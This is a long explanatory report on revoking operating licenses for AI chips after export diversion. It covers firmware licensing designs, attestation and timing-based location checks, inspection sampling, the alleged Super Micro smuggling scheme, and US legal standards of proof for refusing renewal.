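# Revoking AI chip licenses after a detected export diversion

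## What an AI chip operating license is and what counts as diversion

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital message that lets one identified chip run for a limited time or amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new license. Researchers have proposed the scheme largely as a way to enforce export controls on the processors that train and run large AI models. The issuer, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer or several bodies jointly, decides on and signs the licenses. If a chip turned up with someone who had no right to it, the issuer could refuse to sign the next license. There are already export controls, smuggling cases and prosecutions, but operating licenses for AI chips are still a proposal.

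In a hypothetical case, an American company ships 2,000 AI chips to a data center in Malaysia under a US export license that names the data center's operator as the user. Each chip needs an operating license to run, and each license lasts about a week. Nine months later, an inspector finds that 300 chips are missing. Some of them soon turn up in a server hall in another country, with a company that the export license does not name. The issuer then receives the next scheduled requests for operating licenses, which include the device IDs of the 300 missing chips. If it signs licenses for those chips, they keep working for whoever has them, and if it refuses, they stop within days. It could also sign a short provisional license that keeps the chips running while it finds out whether the operator sold them, lost them to theft or sent them away for repair.

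The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that Malaysian police are investigating US allegations that traders were diverting AI chips through the country, including whether Malaysia served as a transit hub or local proxy companies took part. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. The authorities in these cases can use police powers and export law, but they have no operating license to withhold.

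### Two kinds of license

An export license is a government's permission to ship controlled goods to a named destination and user. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licenses for AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces. BIS describes the goods, software, technology and activities under its jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR." That jurisdiction continues after a chip reaches its first buyer and covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use inside one foreign country).

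An operating license is a piece of data that the chip reads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this digital license as unrelated to export approvals. Someone who breaks the terms of an export license risks penalties, but the chip keeps computing. Refusing an operating license stops the chip, though it doesn't directly punish anyone.

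A government could tie a chip's operating license to the terms of its export license. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested an early firmware version of this link in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would apply to exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. A breach of the export license would then be a ground for refusing the next operating license, which raises most of the hard questions about revocation.

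### Petrie's firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the clearest step-by-step account of the mechanism, known in the literature as "offline licensing". Petrie wanted the simplest scheme that could be delivered, even to chips already sold, by updating firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The chip needs no live connection to the license issuer. An owner whose machines are on an isolated network can collect their device IDs, send them to the issuer by email or through a web portal, and load the license files that come back.

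Each license is a small file containing the chip's device ID, a license ID that distinguishes it from earlier licenses, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows. The issuer signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which lets the chip check that the issuer signed this exact file but can't be used to forge a signature. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a current AI chip.

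The chip then works through a loop:

1. When it starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, the chip looks in its local memory for an unused license.
2. It tests what it finds. The device ID must match its own, the license ID must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be sensible (a negative number fails), and the signature must fit the issuer's public key.
3. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID, adds the allowed cycles to a meter and runs normally. If none passes, it sends an error message asking for more licenses and performs no computation.
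4. While it runs, the chip subtracts cycles from the meter. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

In this design, revoking a chip's license means signing no further licenses for that chip. This requires no "off" command, so the owner can't block revocation by unplugging a network cable. Revocation is delayed, however, because the chip keeps any licenses it already holds.

Petrie chose clock cycles over finer measures because they track time in use, every AI chip can count them, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off, not to distinguish between kinds of work. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. The unused part of a license disappears when the chip loses power, so a server that someone unplugs and smuggles abroad needs another license before it will work. It may already have one in storage, however, because Petrie would let chips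 hold several to avoid needless interruptions.

The design does not specify who should issue licenses, though Petrie advises against the chip manufacturer, which might be reluctant to deny a customer a license for fear of bad publicity. Manufacturers could instead pass on licenses that a regulator has signed. Each license might also need signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge licenses.

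### What the chip must have

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. The first is firmware verification with rollback protection. The chip must start only with firmware signed by its manufacturer, and it must reject older signed versions, or an owner could escape the licensing scheme by reinstalling firmware that predates it. A counter that can only increase records the lowest acceptable version, so the chip can reject anything older.

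The other is memory that keeps its contents without power and that an owner cannot easily rewrite. It stores the chip's device ID and the record of used licenses. If an owner could restore an earlier copy of that record, they could reuse one license indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that can change state only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused ones, which limits how many licenses it can ever accept. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a new request containing random data each time it starts, and wait for the issuer to sign it.

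Three other features would help but are not essential: attestation (a report about the chip's identity and state, signed by a key inside the chip), duplicate meters, and seals or casings that reveal tampering. Attestation would also let the issuer check that an owner is using its licenses and not saving them up.

Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public product documents that the H100, a leading AI chip at the time, already had both essential features, although the documents do not reveal how much secure memory remains free. The weak point is physical attack, since someone with the chip and expensive equipment might defeat the meter or the halt. Petrie argues that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be hard. The CNAS report is more cautious. It notes that commercial security features rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically holds the hardware, and estimates that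 leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. Smugglers are such attackers or sell to them, so the CNAS estimate seems the safer guide for diverted chips.

### What the proposals say about diverted chips

The founding texts briefly mention diversion as a reason to have operating licenses. Petrie writes that if a regulator found chips missing during a random inspection, it could stop providing licenses for them. Petrie adds that smuggled chips would otherwise depend on false license applications, and so concedes that the mechanism does nothing against a diverted chip for as long as the issuer believes the application.

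According to CNAS, an operating license would be useful for enforcement if the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in violation of an export control agreement, or if the user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. The second case need not involve diversion, so a chip could lose its license while still with its authorized owner in its authorized location.

The third early text is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. According to its subtitle, the paper aims to find technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from export classifications, so chips might be exported more freely in exchange for having built-in limits. O'Gara and colleagues report that the RAND version has three components: licenses, meters and "throttling actions". The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations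 or data moved to memory. When the license runs out, the chip might shut down entirely, lose one capability or run more slowly. The issuer could therefore respond to a doubtful case more mildly than under Petrie's scheme, which stops the chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues recommend licenses for chips exported to countries where theft or onward shipment is more likely, because licenses would reduce what a thief or smuggler gains.

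None of this settles how an issuer should decide a contested case. O'Gara and colleagues list how to issue licenses as an open problem and call it primarily a matter of policy.

### Whether anyone requires operating licenses now

As of early December 2026, no government requires operating licenses on AI chips, and no manufacturer has announced an AI chip that stops working without one. The closest commercial example O'Gara and colleagues cite is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock certain processor functions. It shows that a license can control what a chip does, but customers buying extra features are very different from smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI hardware as nascent.

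Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support the scheme within a year, but advocates since then have tended to allow more time. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* favors offline licensing to enforce limits on location and end user, but warns that some on-chip mechanisms may need years of research and recommends that BIS consider a staged compliance delay. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want operating licenses as part of a system for pausing AI development, but acknowledge that some of the mechanisms they list, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready to deploy. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 focuses on location checks and reports of diversion.

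### Place, user and use

Diversion is the transfer of a controlled chip, or of access to it, to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. In the newest form, the chip stays in its rack while a customer elsewhere rents it over the internet.

US law reached the three elements at different times. Controls by destination came first. In October 2023 BIS added the user: *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary from that month, describes an export license requirement that applies anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Remote use followed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The same rule extended the destination controls to Malaysia, Indonesia,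 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to present a higher than normal risk of diversion. For AI chips now in Malaysia, with an owner that is neither American nor Chinese, the result is roughly this:

| What the owner does | What changes | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ships the chips to China | Place | A reexport, which needs an export license |
| Moves them to its own second site in Malaysia | Site only | Not a transfer in itself, but possibly a breach of a condition in the export license |
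| Sells them to another Malaysian company | User | An in-country transfer, which needs an export license since November 2026 |
| Sells them to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | User | Needs an export license, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| Rents a large amount of computing to a Chinese company | Use | Needs an export license since November 2026 |
| Rents a small amount to the same company | Use | Outside the new remote-access control |

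The threshold between large and small is 12 million in "total processing performance", a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 of them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's reading of the rule, performance is added up across data centers that work as a linked whole, and the control applies to an owner who begins with permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Data centers that were already renting above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain an export license if they want to continue.

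Whether large-scale rental before November 2026 was also a violation is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of those earlier arrangements significant but contestable. An issuer that treated all past rental to Chinese firms as diversion would be taking a side in that dispute.

Finding a chip in China does not prove diversion. In January 2026, BIS moved export license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to China, on certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. An H200 might be lawful in a Shanghai data center but unlawful in the same company's data center in Malaysia. The issuer has to compare the chip's full circumstances, not just its location, with its particular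 authorization.

Sometimes there will be few records to check a chip's user against. Before 19 November 2026, many AI chips could go to Malaysia without an export license, so no document names their permitted user. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the minister Johari Abdul Ghani as saying that Malaysian authorities are struggling to enforce the new rules because they lack proper records of chip customers. Petrie's scheme could supply some of the missing records, since an application for an operating license might have to state the chips' owner, purpose and location.

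Those statements would come from the owner, though, and the chip in Petrie's design cannot check them. The chip compares a device ID, a license ID, an allowance and a signature. All four are the same whether the chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, so the issuer has to learn of a diversion from another source.

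## How diverted chips are found and what each kind of evidence shows

An issuer needs the device IDs of diverted chips to refuse them operating licenses, but evidence of diversion rarely includes those IDs. An inspector may report an empty rack, a bank may flag a payment, or a warehouse worker may describe changing labels. Someone then has to work out which chips were diverted.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods of checking on exported chips and their buyers. All ten could be in use within about a year. They consider site visits and timing checks on a chip's location highly effective, video inspections moderately effective, and export document checks weak. They expect smugglers to find ways around any single method, so they would run timing checks continuously and send someone to look when a result seems wrong.

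### Counting servers on site

An inspector checks the equipment in the racks against a list of serial numbers. If a thorough search does not find a listed item, that is good evidence that the item has left the building, but the search does not show why it left or where it is now.

The list itself is often poor. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's export records show the total a customer has received over time, not what should be on site today, and that US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception is data centers that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep logs and report twice a year. Without such a log, an inspector in the Malaysian case could count 1,700 chips and not realize that there should be 2,000. An outdated list can also make lawfully scrapped chips look diverted.

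Serial numbers also complicate revocation. The inspector reads a number from a sticker, but the issuer needs the device ID inside the chip, so someone, most likely the manufacturer, has to keep a table matching the two. If a smuggler swaps the stickers on two servers and ships one abroad, the inspector will report the wrong server missing. The issuer will then revoke the licenses of chips still in the data center and keep licensing the diverted ones.

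### The Super Micro case

A US prosecution over Super Micro Computer servers gives a detailed example of how a count can go wrong. The Californian company builds AI servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of its co-founders; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom they call a "fixer". The main public account is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which says that all the facts it describes are allegations.

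Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", as the buyer on paper. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

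According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's own compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space for everything it was buying. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes a passage accusing the defendants of pressing compliance staff to approve shipments.

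EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. KEYT, a California television station, reports a further allegation that one auditor was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun sent over photos and videos of the staged servers.

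Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. According to the Department of Justice, a surveillance recording shows Sun and another broker unboxing dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

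Sun has since pleaded guilty. The court docket dates the plea to 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want them. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice.

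Sun has therefore admitted joining the conspiracies, but a guilty plea is not an admission of every detail in an indictment, so the friendly auditor, the hair dryer and the staging of the August count are still best treated as allegations. The plea also does not prove anything against Liaw or Chang. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and the judge is to sentence Sun in September 2027.

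Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the people they meet with names submitted beforehand, check labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. Testing alone would probably have been enough, since a replica server doesn't start.

### Surprise visits and sample sizes

The staging in December depended on knowing that inspectors were coming. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several security measures the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticizes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, arguing that visits must be random or at very short notice, or the operator can move incriminating objects away first. An operator that has diverted chips instead has to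 bring something in to fill the space where they should be. A week's notice is enough to fill a warehouse with replicas or borrow real servers from another site, but an hour's notice probably isn't.

Random selection helps in a second way, because inspectors who choose servers unpredictably do not have to check them all. Suppose 5% of a large fleet is missing and an inspector picks servers from the full list and asks to see each one. The chance that any one pick is present is 0.95, and the chance that all of *n* picks are present is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, that figure has to fall to 0.05 or less:

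0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The inspector needs to check 59 servers. Once the fleet is large, its size hardly affects this number, and the share of servers missing matters far more. For a fleet of exactly 2,107 servers with 105 missing, the inspector needs to check 58.

| Share missing | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 15% (the share missing in the Malaysian case) | 19 |

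These numbers assume that the inspector chooses which servers to check. If the operator suggests which aisle to visit, the calculation no longer applies. They also assume that the inspector can recognize a dummy. When 5% of the servers have been replaced, an inspector who spots only half of the dummies needs 119 checks instead of 59. An inspector who reads only the stickers could check all 2,107 servers and find nothing wrong.

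A sample can show that some chips are missing, but it doesn't identify the missing chips outside the sample. If the 19 checks in Malaysia turned up three gaps, the issuer would have grounds for a full inventory but wouldn't yet have a list of 300 device IDs.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which the operator has to send back particular chips at short notice. Nobody seems to use this method for export controls yet. The examiner would inspect the chip itself, so a convincing sticker or a staged video would not help hide a diversion. However, the operator would lose the use of the chip for a while.

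### Asking the chip to sign a reply

A serial-number sticker is weak evidence of a chip's identity because an operator can remove or replace it. Attestation gives better evidence because the chip has to use a secret key that the operator cannot remove. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and a report on its firmware and settings, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that device ID. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply will not pass.

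A valid reply proves that the key for that device ID was in use at that moment, which normally means the chip was switched on and connected. A dummy server has no such key, so if the August 2025 audit had required signed replies, the alleged replicas could not have produced any on their own. A computer could also have challenged every server on the list, without sampling.

A chip in Shanghai can sign a reply just as well as one in Malaysia, so the signature doesn't show where the chip is, who owns it, or who is renting it. A more careful smuggler could set up the dummy servers to forward each challenge over the internet to the real servers in China and send back genuine signatures. An inspector on site could prevent this by disconnecting a server from every network and challenging it through a cable, but a remote verifier has to rely on the timing of the replies.

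Attestation also fails if someone extracts a chip's key or makes the chip run firmware that misreports its state. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. These failures help smugglers, since a copied key makes a diverted chip appear compliant.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests a way to identify a chip when the verifier has no access to a signing key. A program measures how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. Small physical differences between chips make the pattern of delays a kind of fingerprint. One chip's pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and a classifier distinguished it from a second chip without error. The two chips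 were different products, though, so the test doesn't show that the method could distinguish one H100 from another. The paper relies on earlier research for that stronger claim.

### Timing the reply

Location verification uses the fact that signals take time to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. Alpay and Alpay write the rule as

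r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

where *r* is the maximum distance from the landmark, *ρ* the round-trip time, *c* the speed of light in a vacuum and *κ* the fraction of that speed at which signals travel in fiber, about two-thirds. A microwave or satellite link can carry signals faster than fiber, which would raise the limit to 150 kilometers per millisecond at most.

Suppose the authorized data center is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the issuer places a landmark nearby, about 3,800 kilometers from Shanghai. The verifier sends many challenges to each chip and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion and detours can only add time.

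| Fastest round trip | Maximum distance from Johor | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is near the site, though it could be in Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is in the region and not in China |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | The chip could be in the data center or in Shanghai |
| No reply | No limit | Nothing about where the chip is |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because a distant chip could not reply as quickly. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to return a signature to Johor over fiber. Relaying the challenge doesn't help the smuggler, since the key is in Shanghai and the signature still has to travel from there to Johor.

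A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the data might have taken an indirect route, the network might have been busy, or the operator might have added a delay on purpose. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 100 kilometers to the calculated distance. A landmark near an approved site can therefore show that a chip is nearby, but not that it has gone to a forbidden site. A quick reply to a landmark in Shanghai could show that, but whoever holds the chip can delay or block the reply.

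Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay provide some of the few measurements from 2026. In their best test, 169 probes around the world timed a rented machine containing a B200, a recent Nvidia chip. One probe's result was physically impossible for its registered position, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the data center its provider named, and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. The closest probe measured 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to 79 kilometers.

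Results were worse where landmarks were scarce. The same method placed an older V100 only to within 270 kilometers, with the nearest reliable probe 298 kilometers away. A simpler test used 30 fixed points to locate a machine in Sofia, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The test ruled out New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

The operators of these machines were cooperating with the tests. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port on the host computer, and the chip's fingerprint was measured separately. The paper argues that the fingerprint defeats relays, but an operator could apparently answer the timing probes in one country and run the fingerprint test on a chip in another. A reply signed inside the chip and timed by the landmark doesn't have this gap.

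Even a 44-kilometer margin of error is too wide for Johor, because a chip moved to Singapore could still fall within it. O'Gara and colleagues recognize this problem for users near a controlled country's border and suggest adding network maps from internet providers. Timing can help detect that a chip has moved, but it shows little about who is using the chip or for what. Greater accuracy would not reveal a sale to another company in the same building or a rental to a customer abroad.

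Estimates of how soon location verification could work vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that software-only checks are feasible in the near future and would likely cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same research for a network of "several dozen" landmark servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a timeline of two to four years and describes the method's precision as relatively low.

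### When a chip does not answer

A diverted chip does not respond to timing checks if its new owner keeps it offline. Nor does a chip with a failed network card, a chip in a building without power, or one on a network that the operator has deliberately isolated. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in storage. That would have mattered in the Super Micro case, where Company-1's servers were supposedly in warehouses, because thousands of unresponsive chips would have been consistent with the cover story.

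Which chips stop responding, and for how long, can narrow the possible causes. If all 2,000 chips in the Malaysian data center stop responding at 2:14 a.m. and resume at 3:00, the likely cause is a power or network failure. If 300 stop responding for three weeks while chips in neighboring racks respond normally, a shared fault is very unlikely, but theft, repair and a lawful move within the company remain possible.

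The House bill, as Rehman quotes it, would require the Commerce Department to mandate a report to BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The bill does not treat the failed check as proof of diversion, but an issuer could use the report to order a visit.

### Paper trails and informants

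Shipping records can show that a seller declared one destination and a carrier delivered to another. An auditor takes a random sample of chips and compares the export license, invoices, bills of lading (a carrier's receipt for goods) and the receiving warehouse's log. Matching documents are only weak evidence against diversion. Avellar and Grunewald expect the check to catch smugglers of low to moderate skill, since more skilled ones can forge papers or hide behind layers of companies. Tracing every chip would also be impractical because resale chains pass through so many small firms.

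Records are more useful when they conflict with physical facts. The alleged false leases in the Super Micro case suggest that somebody had asked whether Company-1 had space for the servers. A buyer's power supply and floor space limit how many chips it can run, and the issuer can check both with third parties. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that a defendant signed a certificate naming a Thai company as end user. A chipmaker had already failed to verify the Thai end user of an earlier order, which never went through.

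*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a researcher named Ramli used customs statistics to identify countries that chips were passing through on their way elsewhere. An issuer can use such data to decide which routes to inspect, but the data covers broad categories of goods and contains no device IDs.

Payment records help identify the people behind a sale. CyberScoop reports that in another smuggling case, money from Chinese sources reached the seller through banks in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. These payments link a buyer to the seller, but a payment from China does not prove where the goods went, and one transfer may cover chips, cables and a year of support.

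Informants can explain what the other evidence leaves unclear, such as who gave the orders and whether the operator knew. In the case CyberScoop describes, an employee told investigators that instructions to put a fake company's labels on Nvidia chips were sent through an encrypted group chat. An undercover agent watched the relabeling. But informants can lie or repeat rumors. A rival may want a competitor's data center shut down, and a defendant cooperating before sentencing has a reason to tell prosecutors what they hope to hear. Few informants will know a device ID. Tips are most useful for deciding where to look and which serial numbers to ask about.

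### Chips that investigators recover

The most direct evidence is the chip itself. If it works and its key is intact, an investigator can connect it to a test machine, request a signed reply and get the device ID without trusting any label. The issuer can then look up that exact chip in its records. In February 2025, BIS seized a shipment of Nvidia hardware in Atlanta that had incorrect shipping information, according to CyberScoop. Chips are much harder to recover once they have reached a foreign buyer, because investigators usually need help from local police.

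Recovering a chip proves where it was on the day it was found. It does not show who moved the chip, or whether the owner named in the export license sold it or lost it to theft. The chip may also have been there lawfully, as an H200 in China can be.

The larger risk of error is in drawing conclusions about chips that investigators did not recover. Smugglers may divert only part of a shipment, so finding ten chips from one order in Shanghai casts suspicion on the rest but doesn't prove that they were diverted. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have accused nine people in a case where 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China. An issuer that revoked the licenses for the whole order would also have stopped the chips in the other 56 servers, without evidence that any of those had entered China.

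## How certain the issuer should be before refusing renewal

An issuer that waits for proof of diversion keeps renewing licenses until it gets it. In a Houston case over $160 million of Nvidia chips, the Justice Department announced charges in December 2025, and the trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026. The judge then postponed it without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). By 15 June, an issuer of weekly licenses that was waiting for a verdict would have renewed each smuggled chip's license more than 25 times. But an issuer that refuses renewal at the first failed check will stop many chips that are where they should be.

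### The standards export law already uses

The least demanding test in export law is the one for the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. The government can list a party when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) introduced this test. The activities must be contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), but they need not be illegal. The bureau's current text also lets the government list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, regardless of who uses it.

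BIS needs somewhat more to issue a temporary denial order, which can cut a company off from US exports before any hearing. Under section 766.24 of the EAR, it must show that the order is necessary in the public interest "to prevent an imminent violation." A violation can be imminent if it is about to happen or if it is likely, and BIS can point to earlier violations that were deliberate, covert or likely to recur. Because the test concerns what the company will do next, BIS does not have to prove every past shipment.

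The EAR's definition of knowledge is harder to place on this scale because it concerns a person's state of mind. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter who suspects that a buyer is a front and deliberately doesn't ask may therefore "know" it. The definition is useful for deciding whom to punish, but it is a poor test for refusing an operating license because chips can end up in the wrong hands without the owner's knowledge, for example if thieves take 300 chips from a careful owner.

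To impose a penalty in a contested administrative case, BIS has to prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it more likely than not occurred. This is the only one of these standards that corresponds to an obvious probability, just over 50%.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, including proof that the defendant acted willfully. Criminal charges require much less, and a grand jury needs only probable cause to indict. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the Houston case, includes the usual reminder that a criminal complaint is an accusation, "not evidence." In October 2026 the owner of a Californian technology company was arrested on a three-count indictment over more than $300 million of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling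 More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). An issuer could reasonably look into every chip the company had handled, but the indictment alone would not make it more likely than not that any particular chip was in China.

### What a refusal most resembles

Refusing renewal most closely resembles issuing a temporary denial order. Both aim to prevent further harm, have to work quickly, and don't require a finding of guilt. On this view, the issuer could refuse renewal once it had good reason to expect that an unauthorized user would have the chip for the coming week.

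Owners and issuers would probably disagree about what to compare a refusal to. An issuer could argue that every operating license is a new permission and that the owner is only an applicant. BIS can turn down an application for an export license without proving that the exporter will break the law, so on this argument it shouldn't have to prove diversion before refusing to renew an operating license. The owner could reply that it has already bought the chip. An exporter who is denied an export license still has the goods and can sell them elsewhere, but a chip without an operating license is close to worthless everywhere. To the owner, refusal looks more like a seizure or a fine, and the government normally has to prove its case before imposing a fine.

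How certain the issuer should be depends largely on how long the refusal lasts. A one-week refusal during an investigation is fairly close to a temporary denial order. A permanent refusal costs the owner the whole value of the chip, which makes the preponderance standard much easier to defend.

Even that standard can go wrong when the issuer applies it to groups. If 74 of the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case did enter China, as prosecutors allege, a server picked at random from that order has a 57% chance of having been diverted. Diversion is then more likely than not for every server in the order, so an issuer could revoke the licenses for all 130 and be wrong about 56 of them. Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher paradox, after an example in which most of the people at a show have not paid and the organizer sues someone only because they were there. The issuer should therefore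 have some evidence about the particular chip, such as a failed check or a sale record, and not just a statistic about its batch. The Entity List's requirement of "specific" facts supports this approach.

### Credible information or a failure to confirm

Much can depend on what triggers an inquiry. The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Huizenga of Michigan introduced in 2025, would require anyone who has received an export license for AI chips to report promptly to BIS after obtaining "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The bill does not define "credible."

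In June 2026 Huizenga offered a different version as an amendment to a larger bill. Under his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The rule would have to take into account a reasonable time for people to verify or repair the mechanism. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would have required this report.

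If the 300 chips in the Malaysian case stopped responding to location checks, the exporter could argue under the 2025 bill that the lack of response is not credible information about anything, and wait. It would also have some reason not to investigate, since it only has to report what it finds out. Under the June amendment, the exporter could have to report the lack of response itself once the time for repairs had passed, and someone would then have to explain where the chips were.

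Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The June amendment moves the burden of producing evidence toward the owner but leaves the burden of persuasion with BIS, which would still have to prove a violation before punishing anyone. If an issuer refused an operating license solely because a check went unanswered, the owner would bear both burdens and have to prove that the chip had not been diverted.

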